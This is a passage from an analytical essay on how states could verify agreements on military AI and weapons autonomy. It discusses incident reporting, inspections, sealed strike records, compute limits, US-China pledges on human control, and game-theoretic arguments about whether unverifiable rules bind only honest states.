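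Incident reporting has a precedent in the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, under which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to inform each other about dangerous encounters between their ships and aircraft. Their officers met every year to discuss these encounters. Küsters and Conradie propose a similar duty to report targeting errors caused by AI and to cooperate in finding the cause. Both crews know when two ships nearly collide, but when software picks the wrong building, the attacker may be the only one who knows that software was involved. Admitting it could also expose commanders to prosecution.

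Challenge inspections are the most intrusive item on the list. Any party to the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand one anywhere on another party's territory, but no state is known to have done so. The inspected state can delay access for up to about five days after notification. That is little time to clean a nerve-agent laboratory, but ample time to change software. If ten technicians were always on duty and each needed ten minutes per drone, they could reload 7,200 drones in five days. Inspectors would therefore be better able to find things that are hard to move or replace, such as an unregistered control station or a drone without its required recorder.

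Küsters and Conradie also discuss a standard layer of software constraints that a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency would audit. They call this their most speculative idea and concede that a state could switch the layer off after the auditors left.

Unlike most verification methods, sealed records could partly survive a war between the parties. A state deposits only codes and times, and the codes for 10,000 attacks would take up less than a megabyte. The state could send these deposits to a neutral government every week without speaking to its enemy. After the war, an inquiry could open the records. Until then, the neutral government would have to keep the attack times from the other side.

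A limit on computing power would affect large models more than the small ones that weapons can carry. Küsters and Conradie favor a limit because chips, power consumption and import records are easier to observe than software, though they acknowledge that it doesn't verify how a model behaves. Training the largest language models requires big data centers, so a limit could slow the development of models for planning and targeting. But a small drone can recognize vehicles with a computer that fits in a hand, like the one investigators found in the Russian drone at Zaporizhzhia. Training smaller models on the outputs of larger ones weakens the limit further. American export controls already restrict China's supply of advanced chips, but the United States imposed them unilaterally to hold China back, and they give neither country a right to inspect anything.

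Neutral inspectors sometimes work in wars between states. The Third Geneva Convention gives the ICRC the right to visit prisoners of war and speak to them in private, and it normally reports its findings confidentially to the detaining authorities. Both sides have a reason to cooperate because each usually holds some of the other's soldiers. States still often refuse access, and the ICRC has said repeatedly that it could not reach all prisoners in the war in Ukraine. With AI, the two sides have no similar reason to cooperate unless they create one, for example by agreeing that each will open one record for every record the other opens.

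### What could Washington and Beijing check?

On November 16, 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, took this as evidence of a growing consensus that AI must never replace human judgment in authorizing or carrying out a nuclear launch. The statement is narrower and mentions only the decision. RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, distinguishes that decision from the use of AI elsewhere in nuclear command, control and communications, which the statement leaves open.

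Most of the danger may lie in that second area. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* warns that AI tools may distort the information leaders see and the choices they consider, for instance by giving commanders a software-generated list of responses. If warning software mistook a satellite launch for an attack and listed three forms of retaliation, and a president picked one within six minutes, the state would still have kept its promise that a human would make the decision.

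Neither government could check even the narrow promise in any detail. Launch procedures are among a state's most closely guarded secrets. There are also no past launches to examine, and a rival might discover a violation only when missiles were already in the air. Each side can read the other's published doctrine and collect intelligence on its command posts, but neither source would show who or what shapes the final decision. The promise is credible mainly because neither leader has an obvious interest in letting a machine start a nuclear war. Perry World House notes that governments have found it easy to disavow algorithms that launch weapons by themselves but have not yet formally committed to renouncing them.

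The two countries went a little further in September 2026, when Xi visited Washington. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that they had agreed on a regular AI dialogue and a channel for AI-related incidents. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. The Chinese summary said that AI "must be kept under human control", and did not limit this to nuclear weapons. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, notes that the agreements contain no verification or enforcement. She calls them confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps meant to make rivals more transparent to each other and reduce the risk of accidental escalation.

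Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Describing the result in a television interview the next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI, and also that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions" (Reuters, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The first promise would cover a single drone strike, while the second could leave most of a war to machines. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

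The narrower promise, that humans will decide whether to launch major operations, would be easy to keep, but a rival would learn very little from it. Governments do not start large operations without generals and political leaders, whatever software they use. When the United States attacked 1,000 targets in Iran on the first day of the war, people had clearly ordered the operation. Their order would satisfy the promise even if nobody had looked at the individual targets.

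Shortly before the September summit, two researchers had proposed more specific rules in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. Reuters summarized them in AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). Melanie Sisson of Brookings would let only humans start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University would prohibit AI from deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems, and would protect energy, finance and healthcare. He also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries cannot use the same words for different levels of autonomy. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

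The victim of a cyberattack could check part of Sisson's rule. Its engineers might find the intrusion and trace it to a foreign service, but they could rarely tell from the code whether an officer had ordered the attack or an AI agent had exceeded its instructions. A ban on all such attacks, whoever starts them, would be easier to verify because the victim would only have to attribute the intrusion to prove a breach. Both states would probably reject such a ban because they may want to use these attacks in a war. Jiang's definition would help only if it included something observable, such as a minimum number of operators or a record of each approval.

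Jiang's military hotline for AI incidents would let one government tell the other that a strange operation was accidental, unauthorized or still under investigation. An attacker could send the same message to gain time, but the receiver can check some of it. If Beijing says that it shut down a faulty program at 14:10, American technicians can see whether the intrusions stopped then. That would confirm when the intrusions stopped, but not that a faulty program caused them.

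The larger problem may be getting an answer. During the "spy balloon" incident of February 2023, Chinese officials refused calls from their American counterparts. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University argues that Chinese officials will not talk until the top leadership has settled on a response, which may take days, while automated cyber exchanges could escalate in minutes. Regular drills might help, and so might authorizing duty officers to share a few agreed facts without asking permission. A channel could also start with slower cases, such as an AI agent found inside a power company's network during peacetime.

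### Do unverifiable rules bind only the honest?

Küsters and Conradie use game theory to make the skeptical argument. A promise that a rival cannot check is "cheap talk", because the rival has no reason to change its own behavior in response. If one army makes its officers review every target and the other lets software decide, the first army acts more slowly because of its restraint and gets nothing in return from its enemy.

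Küsters and Conradie argue that verification need not be perfect. For example, if a secret autonomous mode is worth 10 units to a state and exposure would do it 40 units of harm, cheating is no longer worthwhile once the chance of exposure exceeds 25%. But exposure tends to do less harm in a major war, when the state may already be under sanctions and its enemy is already fighting as hard as it can. If the harm is only 8 units, cheating is worthwhile even when detection is certain. Küsters and Conradie acknowledge that reputation may fail to restrain states in acute conflict for similar reasons.

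Gubrud and Altmann, however, point to rules that states regularly respect without any formal compliance measures, including the bans on expanding "dumdum" bullets, on fragments that X-rays cannot detect and on blinding lasers. A skeptic can answer that armies gave up little of military value by accepting these bans, and that the wounds would expose a violation. Autonomy has more military value, and its use is much harder to detect.

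History suggests that states' compliance depends at least as much on how much a rule hampers their forces as on whether others can check it. In the 1930s the main naval powers agreed that a submarine must bring a merchant ship's crew to safety before sinking the ship. Violations were easy to see, but surfacing to rescue the crew endangered the submarine, and the rule collapsed in the Second World War. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor. The 1925 ban on using chemical weapons had no inspectors, yet the main European armies largely refrained from gassing each other in that war, partly because each could retaliate. Italy had used gas against Ethiopia a few years earlier, and Iraq later used it against Iran. In both cases the victims had little ability to retaliate in kind.

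Reciprocity is difficult for rules on autonomy because it requires each side to know what the other is doing. If an army wrongly concludes that enemy drones choose their own targets, it may let its own drones do the same. Even a modest exchange of evidence could prevent this. For example, the accused army could open a single sealed record.

Training and the risk of exposure do not depend on what the enemy does. Soldiers who have always confirmed a target in two steps will probably go on doing so in a war, particularly if their equipment requires it. A large program to convert drones would also involve many programmers, technicians and officers, any of whom could disclose it. Gubrud and Altmann would require national laws that oblige soldiers and citizens to refuse to take part in violations and to report them. This would work far better in countries with a free press and independent courts,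 so the skeptics are partly right that such rules weigh more heavily on open societies.

Küsters and Conradie reply that democracies should keep their restraints whatever their enemies do, because the duty to spare civilians still holds when the other side breaks it. They also argue that avoiding errors saves munitions and preserves support abroad. Their case is convincing for an attack on a fixed building, which will still be there after the hour it might take to check a recent photograph. It is less convincing for a drone attack under jamming. At the midpoints of Bondar's estimates for Ukraine, a unit that had to keep an operator in control until impact would lose four fifths of its successful attacks, and few commanders would accept that in return for an enemy's unverified promise to do the same.
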